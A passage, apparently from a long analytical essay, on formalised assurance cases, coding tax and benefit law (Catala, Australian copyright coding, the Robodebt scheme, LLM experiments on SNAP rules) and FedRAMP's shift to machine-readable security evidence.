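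Somebody had to notice the two meanings before defining them separately, and by then the flaw in the argument was already visible on paper. Separate definitions help later, in a case with hundreds of claims by many authors, because everyone who uses the term has to specify which office they mean. The definitions can't stop a clerk from recording the purchase as a safety approval, and they miss any ambiguity that nobody has thought of yet, such as which version of Heron the board approved.

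Graydon also worried that formalising an assurance case could make a system less safe. The case has to inform managers, operators and mechanical engineers, many of whom can't read formal logic. They might understand a formal argument less well and make more mistakes.

### Rushby's division of labour

In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) had already argued for formalising assurance cases. He distinguishes doubts about an argument's logic from doubts about its authors' knowledge of the system. A machine can almost eliminate doubts about the logic, leaving reviewers free to concentrate on the premises. He also proposes giving each premise a switch, so that a reviewer who doubts it can turn it off and see whether the conclusion still follows.

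His example is a short safety case for a control system with a primary and a secondary protection system. As soon as he began to formalise it, he noticed that the paragraph on software development had no clear connection to the rest of the argument. Once he had repaired this, the prover confirmed that the system was safe, given the premises. Rushby then imagines a review:

1. The reviewers worry that both protection systems could fail together, so the developers add this as a new hazard. They also add a rule that dealing with each failure separately is enough to deal with the combination.
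2. The reviewers doubt the new rule and switch it off. The proof fails.
3. The developers cite a similar system that has handled the same hazard, and the proof succeeds again.
4. The reviewers doubt that the two systems are similar enough. They switch off this premise too, and the proof fails once more.
5. The developers reply that the two lines of argument are independent and are strong enough in combination. The reviewers agree to assume that at most one of their doubts is justified, and the proof succeeds.

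At every stage, the prover showed whether a particular doubt mattered. But the result depends on the assumption in the last step, which the prover treats as true, with no degrees of confidence. If the earlier system and the new one share an undiscovered design flaw, both doubts could be justified at once.

Graydon agrees that people must review the premises, but he denies that they can do so separately from the logic. A measured running time for a program may be accurate if nothing interrupts the program. It isn't good enough if the argument later uses it for a program that other tasks do interrupt, so the reviewer has to follow the reasoning to judge the premise. Switches like Rushby's partly answer this objection by showing which conclusions depend on a premise, but they don't show that the premise has a hidden condition.

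Graydon proposed experiments to settle the matter. In one, some volunteers would look for every kind of fallacy in an argument while others looked only for informal ones. The researchers would compare the groups' times and count the formal fallacies that people missed. Another experiment would measure how well managers and engineers understand formal and informal versions of the same case. He credited Rushby as the only one in the survey to acknowledge that the benefits were still a hypothesis.

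### Just enough formality

Torin Viger and colleagues at the University of Toronto proposed a compromise, which they called "just enough formality". They formalise only the steps that break a claim into smaller ones. Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, explain how it works and implement it in Lean. A claim has to say that every member of a set *X* has a property *P*. A step that splits the claim *C* into smaller claims *C*₁ to *C*ₙ counts as deductive if

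$$(C_1 \land C_2 \land \dots \land C_n) \Rightarrow C$$

An engineer can split the set or the property. To split the set in Rushby's aviation example, the engineer would make one claim for each operating mode and then prove that the claims cover every mode in *X*. A prover can check this coverage, but people must again judge whether *X* includes every mode of the real aircraft.

Murphy and colleagues also tried to spare engineers from writing Lean. Their tool has a catalogue of about 30 common patterns, such as one event always coming before another. When the user picks a pattern, the tool searches for a proof. They demonstrated it on the order of paying, serving and restarting in a vending machine.

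This seems the most sensible of the three positions. It uses the prover where an omission is easy to define and easy for a person to overlook, and it leaves the rest of the case in English, so most of Graydon's readers can still follow it. But it doesn't provide the evidence he asks for. A vending machine example can show that the method works, but not that it finds errors an ordinary review would miss.

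### When proofs become cheap

Language models have started to take over the formalising. In Chen, Deng and Du's *Trusta* (2023), a model suggests how to break a claim into smaller ones and translates them into formulas, which the user can correct. A constraint solver then looks for a counterexample, a case where the smaller claims are all true and the main claim is false. If there is none, the step is sound.

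One example that Trusta gives the language model is the claim that an emergency hotline responds in under 30 seconds on average. It rests on two smaller claims, that staff pick up in under 10 seconds and send help in under 20. Written as formulas with no further premises, these claims allow a counterexample, because nothing connects the three times. Adding the premise that the response time is the sum of the other two rules out the counterexample. But the premise is false if the clock for sending help starts only after the caller has given an address, so someone who knows how the hotline measures its times has to check it.

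Chen and colleagues compared the output of three language models with 57 human-written fragments of assurance cases. The average similarity in meaning was mostly between 50% and 80%, and 18 fragments matched completely. The models, which included ChatGPT-4, are long out of date, and newer ones would probably score higher. Similarity to human-written safety cases is a weak measure of quality, though, because reviewers have found many fallacies in those cases.

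More recently, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts and Beyond*, used language models to build machine-checked assurance cases for C libraries. Their framework, Accord, established memory safety, which rules out a common class of security bugs, for 259 functions across seven cases, including industrial cryptographic code. In two cases, it also established that the code computes the right results. Human review took between about 10 minutes and 8 hours per case. The material Accord presents to reviewers includes a description of how other programs may use the library, and the guarantee holds only if those programs follow it.

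Other researchers are automating the review. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) is about language models that review assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about software that rates the defeaters that language models write. These tools could give a human reviewer more objections to consider. But if similar models write the case, raise objections to it and grade those objections, they may all miss the same flaws.

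In 2026 AI agents also produced computer-checked versions of very large mathematical proofs within weeks, as Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* and Axiom Math in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. At that speed, the effort required is no longer much of an objection to formalising. With such agents, Praxis would have had little reason to leave out its invariants, and a check that rarely finds an error can be worth running if it takes almost no effort. Graydon's point about readers still applies, because a manager who relies on an English translation of a formal argument needs someone to confirm the translation is right.

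Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make validation easy, and the successes in mathematics can be misleading here. Mathematicians usually agree on what a famous theorem means long before anyone proves it, so nearly all the work is in the proof. For a security requirement, much of the difficulty is finding the right statement. An AI system could prove Tokeneer's formula in minutes, but it could prove a subtly wrong formula just as quickly. If people formalise more requirements because proofs are easier, they will also have more formulas to validate.

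Reviewers can use quick proofs to test a formula, though. They could ask for a proof that the door can open at all, since a door that never opens would satisfy SFR1. They could also delete the visitors' permitted hours from the model and check whether the second requirement still passes, which would suggest that its formula is vacuous. But these tests can't show whether the requirement that Tokeneer must "possess" a card was meant to cover a card already back in the visitor's pocket.

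## Tax and benefit law written as computer code

Programmers who turn a statute into code can't rewrite an awkward requirement, as Tokeneer's developers could have, because only the legislature can change the words and the courts decide what they mean. Governments still need such programs, since no tax office could calculate millions of tax bills by hand. Supporters of "rules as code" want governments to write these programs openly and systematically. They often start with tax and benefits, where much of the law is already a calculation written in prose.

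### Catala: a program beside each article

In French agencies, lawyers usually write a detailed description of what a statute requires, and programmers turn the description into code, often without looking at the statute again. These descriptions tend to be ambiguous, so programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) propose a programming language that lets lawyers and programmers work from the same document. Each paragraph of the law appears in full, followed by its code. A programmer writes the code while a lawyer checks it.

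Statutes are awkward to program because they give the general rule first and the exceptions later. For example, Section 121 of the US tax code exempts up to 250,000 dollars of profit from selling a home, and a later paragraph substitutes 500,000 dollars for some married couples. In most programming languages, the programmer would test for the special cases first, so the code would be in a different order from the law. In Catala, the programmer can keep the order of the law and mark the later rule with the word `exception`.

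An invented law on heating grants would look roughly like this:

```text
Article 1. A household receives a heating grant of $200.

    definition grant equals $200

Article 2. If the household's income is more than $30,000,
the grant is $100.

    exception definition grant
      under condition income >$ $30,000
      consequence equals $100
```

A household with an income of 25,000 dollars gets 200 dollars, and one with 35,000 dollars gets 100.

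Now suppose that the legislature adds an Article 3, which sets the grant at 300 dollars if anyone in the household is over 75. The programmer adds a second exception in the same form. If a household has an income of 35,000 dollars and includes an 80-year-old, both exceptions apply, and the law doesn't settle which one counts. Catala handles exceptions as follows:

- If no exception applies, the general rule sets the grant.
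- If exactly one exception applies, that exception sets it.
- If two apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error that points to both.

Suppose two articles of a law give the same household different benefit amounts, and the law doesn't say which article takes priority. A typical Python program would use the amount from whichever article it checked first, and people might not notice the gap in the law. A program written in Catala, a programming language for legislation, would report an error. A lawyer would then have to decide which article takes priority, and the programmer would record the decision in the code. But the error appears only when the program runs on such a household, so somebody still has to think of testing one.

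The work is slow because the lawyer and programmer have to consider every possible situation. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of Section 121. The exemption requires the seller to have owned the home and lived in it for two of the last five years. Catala has no built-in "year", so the programmer had to write two years as 730 days, based on the regulations. The programmer also had to state explicitly that the two years of ownership and two years of residence need not overlap.

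Merigoux and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that the central steps in translating Catala programs into a simpler language preserve their meaning. As with Tokeneer, the proof can't show that the formal version matches the English one.

### A missing exemption in French family benefits

The team then encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. The program came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. On their test cases, it gave the same results as the government's online simulator.

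The simulator had no option for a child in the custody of social services, so the team opened its source code, which is public as part of a project called OpenFisca. They found that the code omitted an unrelated rule in article L755-12, which exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap on the benefit. OpenFisca's programmers corrected the code after Merigoux and colleagues reported the error. The test cases had evidently not included such a family, and the team could find the error only because they could read the code.

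It is less clear whether lawyers can check code by reading it. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of Section 121 in Catala to 18 French law students who had never programmed. They had deliberately changed a "less than or equal" sign to "greater than or equal". After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven had spotted the error.

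Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after a two-hour crash course, and the students were also new to American tax law. The result is less encouraging for an auditor, because five people certified a program that contained a reversed comparison. Running the program on a few sellers with known answers would probably have exposed the error in minutes, so lawyers may help more by writing test cases than by reading code.

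### Three coders and one copyright act

Catala relies on a lawyer to confirm what the law means, but two lawyers may read it differently. In late 2020, Alice Witt and colleagues in Australia asked three legally trained research assistants to separately encode the same sections of the Copyright Act. In *ICAIL 2021*, the blogger gauntlet173 welcomed the decision to give the technology to domain experts and see how differently they used it.

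The coders used Turnip, a language for rules about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They defined terms, which are statements that can be true or false, then combined them into if-then rules. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as fair use of a work for research or study. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on a shared list of terms, then encoded three other sections alone.

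Witt and colleagues divided the number of terms and rules that each pair of coders had in common by the average number the two had written. They repeated the calculation after removing differences in naming, tense and structure.

| Average overlap between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
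| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

The meeting clearly helped with vocabulary, though people who work from the same list of terms are bound to share more of them. The rules still differed widely. But these figures measure how similar the code looks, and different code can give the same answers. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two, and the two versions count as different even though they always agree. The 0% therefore exaggerates the disagreement. Running all three programs on the same copyright disputes and comparing the verdicts would be a better measure.

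Some of the differences did affect the meaning. The Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when someone decides whether a use for research or study is fair. One coder entered them as ordinary facts rather than obligations, so that version doesn't require anyone to consider them. Two coders also differed on whether to treat "research or study" as one term or two. Either purpose is enough for the exception, so the verdict may be the same. But an Australian court has considered the two purposes separately, and the single term hides that there are two questions.

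Three people are too few to generalise from, and they encoded different sections each week. They had also worked together on the same project, and strangers could well agree less. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers once treated legal coding largely as literal translation and now increasingly treat it as interpretation. If coding is interpretation, coders should record their reasons as well as their rules. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) treats the path from the text to the rules as an explanation of the code.

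### Words that need a decision first

Lawyers call a term open-textured if its boundary is uncertain, as with "reasonable" or "appropriate". Under the Copyright Act, one factor in deciding whether someone authorised an infringement is whether they took reasonable steps to prevent it. Suppose that a visitor to a library photocopies an entire novel. A programmer could deal with "reasonable" in two ways:

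```python
reasonable = has_warning_sign(photocopier)

reasonable = ask_official("Did the library take reasonable steps?")
```

The first line gives the same answer every time, but it creates a new rule that neither parliament nor a court has made. For example, a library with a sign hidden behind a plant would pass. The second line keeps the Act's question and leaves the answer to a person. The program only checks that somebody has answered and works out what follows from the answer.

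Witt's coders generally chose the second way, marking such terms with an asterisk and a note that a person had to interpret them, in some cases after reading the relevant court decisions. The Act's list of factors was also easy to miscode. It "includes" the factors it names but isn't limited to them, so a program that tests only those wrongly treats the list as complete.

Legislators often choose vague words deliberately, so that a law can cover technology that doesn't exist yet. A requirement for "appropriate" testing of AI models would have this advantage, but somebody would have to decide what counts, as with "safety evaluation" in the invented 90-day release policy. Whoever writes the first kind of line makes that decision for every future case, and programmers may make it without noticing.

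### Robodebt: correct arithmetic on the wrong income

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits automatically. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

The system compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that recipients had declared. If the two differed, the recipient had to explain the difference online. If the recipient didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the entire tax year. It then calculated a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid. But under the Social Security Act,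 entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight.

In a hypothetical case, a worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits with no income for the other 13. The employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year. Under a simplified benefit formula, the worker gets 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above 200 dollars.

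```python
def benefit(income):
    return max(0, 500 - 0.5 * max(0, income - 200))

average = 26000 / 26            # 1,000 dollars a fortnight
paid = benefit(0)               # 500 dollars
entitled = benefit(average)     # 100 dollars
debt = 13 * (paid - entitled)   # 5,200 dollars
```

This person declared every fortnight correctly and owes nothing. The program calculates a debt of 5,200 dollars, which the scheme's 10% penalty would raise to 5,720. The arithmetic is right, and the `benefit` function matches the invented rule. The mistake is giving the function an average, because a yearly total can't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

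Many of the people the scheme targeted had uneven incomes. According to an expert report for the inquiry, which its author described in Austaxpolicy, many recipients did not work standard full-time hours, and students' earnings followed the academic year rather than the tax year. Since 1980, governments had amended the law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Averaging was therefore likely to produce wrong results for people who had taken the work that governments encouraged.

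Robodebt also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. Better programming could have fixed these bugs, but the averaging worked as its designers intended.

Before the scheme, officials reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, and asked employers for details if they couldn't resolve one with the recipient. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion.

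### An audit that approved the rules

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A note to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary.

In early 2017, after newspapers reported many false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system and concluded that its business rules, the written logic behind the program, accurately captured the requirements of law and policy. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation, and that another had intentionally misled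 colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal.

The deception explains part of the failure, but the Ombudsman also had reason to be suspicious. His office asked for earlier legal advice, received the 2014 opinion, and accepted a weak explanation of why it no longer applied. His report concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the available information". In a sense they were, as is the sum for the invented worker if the yearly total is the only information available. An auditor who compared that worker's result with the Act's fortnightly rule would have seen the error.

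### Which version counts?

In Australia, only the courts can settle what a statute means, so coded law is one interpretation among others. The courts rule only on actual disputes, so a government can't ask them in advance whether its program is right. Some supporters of rules as code would give the code a higher status. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* quotes an OECD definition in which the code is "an official version of rules".

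If both versions are official, someone must decide which prevails when they differ. The text is probably the safest choice, since legislators debated it and citizens can read it. A court could also resolve the conflict between Articles 2 and 3 of the heating law by asking what the legislature intended to achieve, whereas the Catala program can only stop. Merigoux and colleagues cite Layman Allen, an early advocate of logic in legal drafting, who wrote in 1956 that courts should keep some of their role in filling gaps.

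Robodebt shows that giving legal text priority over code can mean little in practice. The Federal Court didn't rule until 2019, in Amato, that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. For the previous four years, the department had treated the code's output as what people owed unless they managed to challenge it. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so few people could tell what to challenge. Some members of the administrative tribunal had already set debts aside because averaging proved nothing about actual income. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

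### Publish the code, test it, draft it with the law

Supporters of rules as code could reply that they propose encoding the Act and comparing the system with it, which nobody did for Robodebt.

One proposal is to publish the code. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider having a body audit automated decisions. In the United States, the Beeck Center's *Benefit Eligibility Rules as Code* recommends incentives for state and local governments to use open-source code for benefit rules. OpenFisca's missing exemption is good evidence for publication. Robodebt is weaker evidence, because critics worked out the flaw without the code. The Australian Council of Social Service explained it to the minister in December 2016, but the scheme continued for almost three years. Publication would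 have helped individuals more than critics, by showing them how the system had arrived at their debts.

Another suggestion is to test the code on cases. The case of the worker with 13 fortnights of wages would alone have exposed the error in averaging, if a lawyer had worked out the expected answer from the Act. If a tester had taken the expected answer from the business rules, it would have been a debt of 5,200 dollars, and the code would have passed the test. Merigoux and colleagues found that budget limits reduced the number and quality of test cases in a French agency. In Australia, the department introduced the online system nationwide without properly evaluating its pilots.

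The most ambitious suggestion is to draft the law and the code together, so that a question like the one about the 80-year-old comes up while legislators can still answer it. For Robodebt, this would have meant asking parliament to approve averaging. The Royal Commission thought such a law would certainly have met opposition, because it would have retroactively changed the basis on which people had received their benefits. The prospect of that opposition may be the best argument for joint drafting, but it would also have given the officials who left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal a reason to avoid joint drafting. Several of the inquiry's other recommendations address such omissions more directly. For example, each new budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question.

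### Language models as legal coders

Encoding law by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. According to the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI*, two teams at Georgetown University were among the first to study rules as code for US benefits extensively. In March 2025 they published four experiments on SNAP, which helps people buy food, and Medicaid, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Each state has its own rules, some in manuals of around a thousand pages.

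In the first experiment, the teams asked chatbots who could get these benefits. The answers were mostly relevant, but when the question covered all the criteria at once, they scored only 2 out of 5 for completeness. Giving GPT-4o the official manuals did not solve this. Its answers about SNAP scored above 4 for accuracy in all six states, but between 1.7 and 3.2 for completeness. One of the worst answers gave an age range of 53 to 59 as the first condition for getting SNAP in Georgia.

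Incomplete answers are a serious problem for code because a program that leaves out an exception still runs. OpenFisca's programmers made this kind of mistake with the overseas families, and nobody noticed until someone else compared the code with the law.

The third experiment was more successful. The teams wrote a template with a slot for each rule, such as the income limit for a family of a given size, and asked GPT-4o to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without a search tool, the model got every income and asset limit wrong. With a search tool that supplied passages from the manuals, the model filled in almost everything correctly. One of the exceptions was Georgia's certification period. The relevant passage was missing from the document collection, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the slot empty.

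In the fourth experiment, GPT-4o wrote Python code to decide whether someone applying for SNAP in Georgia had to register for work. The teams compared a simple prompt, a detailed prompt, and a sequence in which the model wrote a summary, then an outline of the logic, then the code. They concluded that models do better with detailed prompts and simple rules, and that people still have to review the results.

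GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Researchers have since used language models to extract rules from AI policies too. Someone will still have to design the template, even with better models. The Georgetown teams chose the slots and looked up the correct values by hand, so they had already decided which parts of the manuals mattered. An exemption without a slot would be missing from the program even if the model filled in every value correctly.

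## FedRAMP: a government programme that asks for machine-readable security evidence

Cloud security requirements are usually vaguer than tax rules. A company might be required, for example, to limit network traffic "appropriately". The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies cloud services for use by US federal agencies, leaves such requirements in English. Under its newest scheme, each company writes its own automated tests to check whether it meets them and shares the results as structured data.

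### A thousand pages of description

Since 2011 FedRAMP has given agencies a common security assessment, so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. On the older route, called Rev5, a cloud provider writes a system security plan explaining how it meets each control from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An independent assessor audits the service, and each agency then decides for itself whether to use it. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* replaces the word "authorization" with "certification" because many people wrongly thought that FedRAMP's approval decided this for the whole government.

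*Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) reports that these plans often run to 800–1,000 pages or more. The main problem, though, is the process FedRAMP described in early 2026, in which one person writes a narrative for each control, another reads it, and nothing ties the text to the system itself. In 1990, NIST reviewed the security plans of federal agencies and could not tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about the Nimrod safety case in 2009.

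The plans also go out of date. Rev5 let providers leave their documents unchanged for up to a year, while a cloud company may change its software several times a day.

### OSCAL, from catalogue to remediation plan

In 2016 NIST and FedRAMP began to develop the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a standard data format for the documents in a security assessment, with a separate model for each kind of document. A hypothetical service with 40 servers might use these models as follows for a control on firewalls, which filter network traffic.

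| OSCAL model | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | All the available controls | Block network traffic by default and allow it by exception |
| Profile | The controls that a type of system needs | Medium-risk services need this control |
| Component definition | How a product can help to meet controls | This firewall blocks any traffic that no rule allows |
| System security plan | How one system meets its controls | All 40 servers use this firewall |
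| Assessment plan | What the assessor will test | Try to connect to closed ports on ten servers |
| Assessment results | What the assessor found | One server accepted a connection |
| Plan of action and milestones | Which weaknesses remain, and when the provider will fix them | Close the port by 15 December |

The files refer to one another, so software can trace an overdue repair back to the control it affects. It can also run form checks, such as checking that the plan addresses every control in the profile. But the entry "All 40 servers use this firewall" is still a sentence somebody typed, as in a safety case stored in the SACM format. Researchers have since extended OSCAL to requirements for AI.

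Hardly any cloud providers adopted OSCAL. FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations in 2025, and none of the submissions used it. FedRAMP blames a chicken-and-egg problem, since agencies have no structured files to read until providers produce them. Providers also had little to gain, because converting a 1,000-page plan to OSCAL takes work and the assessor still has to check the same claims.

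### Key Security Indicators

US law requires FedRAMP to automate "security assessments and reviews". In an April 2025 draft, FedRAMP argued that producing and reviewing documents automatically would not be enough. Its new scheme, FedRAMP 20x, therefore replaces written narratives with Key Security Indicators, which are capabilities that a service must demonstrate. FedRAMP hoped that software could often use a system's settings to give a true-or-false answer on whether the service has a capability.

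The wording has since moved away from that ideal. In the draft, providers were to configure firewalls or similar servers to limit inbound and outbound traffic. In the current version, from FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), providers "persistently" review their systems to ensure that they are "appropriately configured" to limit this traffic. Most of the more than 40 indicators now call for a repeated review. "Appropriately" is as open-textured as "reasonable" in the Australian Copyright Act, and here the provider has to interpret it. *Time for a Change*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that providers are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods.

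This flexibility makes sense because an email service and a video service need different kinds of traffic. But it also means that software can check only what the provider chose to test.

FedRAMP requires more of providers in higher certification classes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that Classes B, C and D correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels, while Class A is a new entry level. Under FedRAMP's certification rules (2026), a Class C provider on the 20x route needs at least two automated methods for each indicator, and a Class D provider needs four. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires Class C providers to check their machines at least every three days.

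Some indicators are poorly suited to automation, such as whether executives support the provider's security goals. Software could count the security meetings that the chief executive attended, but an executive can attend them all and still refuse requests for security funding. Under the rules, a provider can argue that a particular measure does not need automation.

An independent assessor examines all the indicators at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to review the measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not to rely on documents or screenshots. For a firewall, the provider has to show that the blocking rules are in place and that they actually block traffic. FedRAMP calls the second of these "validation". The broader judgement of whether a test fits its requirement is also part of the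 process, but FedRAMP calls it "verification" that the measures demonstrate the indicator.

### What a provider would measure and submit

Suppose that the company behind the invented model Heron offers it to agencies as a cloud service on 40 servers and applies for Class C. For the indicator on network traffic, it might write this test:

```python
ALLOWED_PORTS = {443}

def restricted(server):
    open_ports = {rule.port for rule in server.inbound_rules
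                  if rule.source == "0.0.0.0/0"}
    return open_ports <= ALLOWED_PORTS

result = all(restricted(s) for s in servers)
```

A port is a numbered entry point for network traffic, and encrypted web traffic usually uses port 443. "0.0.0.0/0" means every address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. A server passes if 443 is the only port it opens to all those addresses, and the result is "true" if every server passes.

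For its second method, the company could run a program outside its network that tries to connect to every port on every server. This would test what the firewall does, not just how engineers have set it up.

On 29 November an engineer opens port 22, which administrators use for remote access, to fix a fault on one server, and forgets to close it. That night's test fails, and the company closes the port the next morning. An assessor who visited once a year would probably never have known. In simplified form, the company's record could look like this:

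```json
{
  "indicator": "KSI-CNA-RNT",
  "measures": "Firewall rules compared with allowed ports; connection attempts from outside",
  "cycle": "daily",
  "metrics": [
    {"date": "2026-11-28", "servers": 40, "restricted": 40},
    {"date": "2026-11-29", "servers": 40, "restricted": 39},
    {"date": "2026-11-30", "servers": 40, "restricted": 40}
  ]
}
```

This would go into the document that replaces the security plan under FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026). The company would also have to include the assessor's findings and explain why its measures demonstrate the indicator and why the automation is accurate. Class C requires the daily figures for up to a year where they exist, with summaries of the past month and year.

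Reading the test itself would show an assessor several faults that these figures hide:

- The test ignores IPv6, the newer address system. A port that is open to every IPv6 address would pass.
- The indicator covers outbound traffic too, but the test looks only at inbound rules. An intruder could send stolen data anywhere.
- If the list of servers fails to load, the test runs on an empty list and returns "true".

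Code review is therefore probably the most valuable part of the new method, but it can't find everything. If the company has forgotten about a 41st server, neither the test nor the connection attempts will cover it. Another indicator requires automatically generated inventories, which would help if the forgotten server is in an account the inventory software can see.

FedRAMP also publishes schemas, which specify the fields a file must have, and an online tool that checks files against them. The tool checks only a file's form, so a file of invented numbers could pass. The allegations against the compliance company Delve concern invented evidence of this kind.

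### Rules published as data

On 24 June, FedRAMP released the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which contain the final rules for 20x and new rules for Rev5. It publishes them as a JSON file, the same format as the record above. FedRAMP's *Source Data* describes this file as the source of truth, and FedRAMP generates the web pages from it. This avoids having two official versions that disagree, a problem governments face when they publish both a statute and a program.

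Although the file is machine-readable, each rule in it is still an English sentence, with words like "must" or "should" to mark how binding it is. Software can list every rule for Class C or report which ones changed last month, but it can't work out from the file whether a service follows the rules.

Auditors can use the change history to look up what a rule said on a given date. On 25 June, a day after the release, FedRAMP removed a stray reference to Class B from one rule. On 13 October it revised the list of related NIST controls for most of the indicators.

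One rule requires a provider to treat any out-of-date statement about a control in its record as a vulnerability, just like a flaw in its software. Under a rule like this, the company behind Heron would have had to correct a release record that still described version 2.0.

### Two pilots and a first full certification

Teuscher took part in the first pilot, in spring and summer 2025, and led the submissions for several products. He reports that the work needed only one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and built on earlier audits. His products had already gone through much of the necessary work for other standards, so a company starting from nothing would need more people. He also says that 20x reduces the time and cost of getting approval, but he doesn't give figures for either 20x or Rev5, or say how close his team came to FedRAMP's goal of automating at least 80% of the requirements.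 He had worked for a vendor of FedRAMP compliance software, but he had also been through a Rev5 assessment and could compare the two.

The second pilot tested the method at the Moderate level from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions, approved the first services on 6 March, and had approved six more providers by 27 April. It had limited entry to priority AI services, a few critical tools such as compliance software, and companies that had passed the first pilot. The participants were probably better at automation than most companies.

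FedRAMP concluded that providers could fit automated tests into their existing tools and that the indicators adapt easily to higher levels of security. It also reported, under the heading "Vibes", that assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deep and how broad their testing should be. This uncertainty matters because if one assessor reads every line of a provider's tests and another reads only a few, their approvals mean different things. The final rules call for code review "as appropriate", which leaves much of the question open.

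Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first Class C certification under the full rules in the autumn. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture could now use Perplexity's product. By then, seven services had Class A certifications, 12 had pilot certifications in Class B, and about 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had pilot certifications in Class C. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco.

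### The retreat on older certifications

More than 500 cloud services hold the older Rev5 certifications. In early 2026 FedRAMP published a request for comment, RFC-0024, proposing that these services also supply machine-readable packages. Any service that had not done so by 30 September 2027 would have lost its certification. Providers could have used OSCAL or another public format that at least five of them had agreed on.

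The proposal also encouraged providers to replace narratives with data taken directly from their systems, and it ruled out generative AI as a source of that data. The exclusion makes sense because a language model can write a plausible description of a firewall without inspecting it.

FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026, notice NTC-0009) reports that a significant majority of commenters had deep concerns about the complexity of converting materials they had built up by hand over years. Nearly all asked for more time. FedRAMP then limited the full requirement to Class D and moved the deadlines into 2027, but the final rules changed the plan again.

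| | RFC-0024, early 2026 | NTC-0009, March 2026 | Final rules, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes B and C | Full package in an approved machine-readable format | Mostly semi-structured text | Security record and overview in JSON |
| Class D | Same as B and C | Full machine-readable package | Same as B and C, plus separate materials for each service |
| New applications | 30 September 2026 | 1 January 2027, or 1 May for Class D | 1 January 2027 |
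| Existing services | Next annual assessment after 30 September 2026 | Next annual assessment after 1 November 2027 | For the security record, the first assessment that starts after 1 August 2027 |

The final rules therefore reverse part of the retreat. They require JSON from all three classes, and the date for new Class D applications is four months earlier than in the March notice. But they require less content in the files. Providers need only give "short and simple high-level summaries" of how they meet each control, and a valid JSON file can consist mostly of prose. Providers may use OSCAL in some cases but never have to.

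FedRAMP has also dropped several of the documents that OSCAL's models represent. It no longer requires a separate assessment plan or assessment report, and a list of accepted weaknesses replaces the plan of action and milestones. FedRAMP says providers mostly used plans of action and milestones to tolerate weaknesses for a long time anyway.

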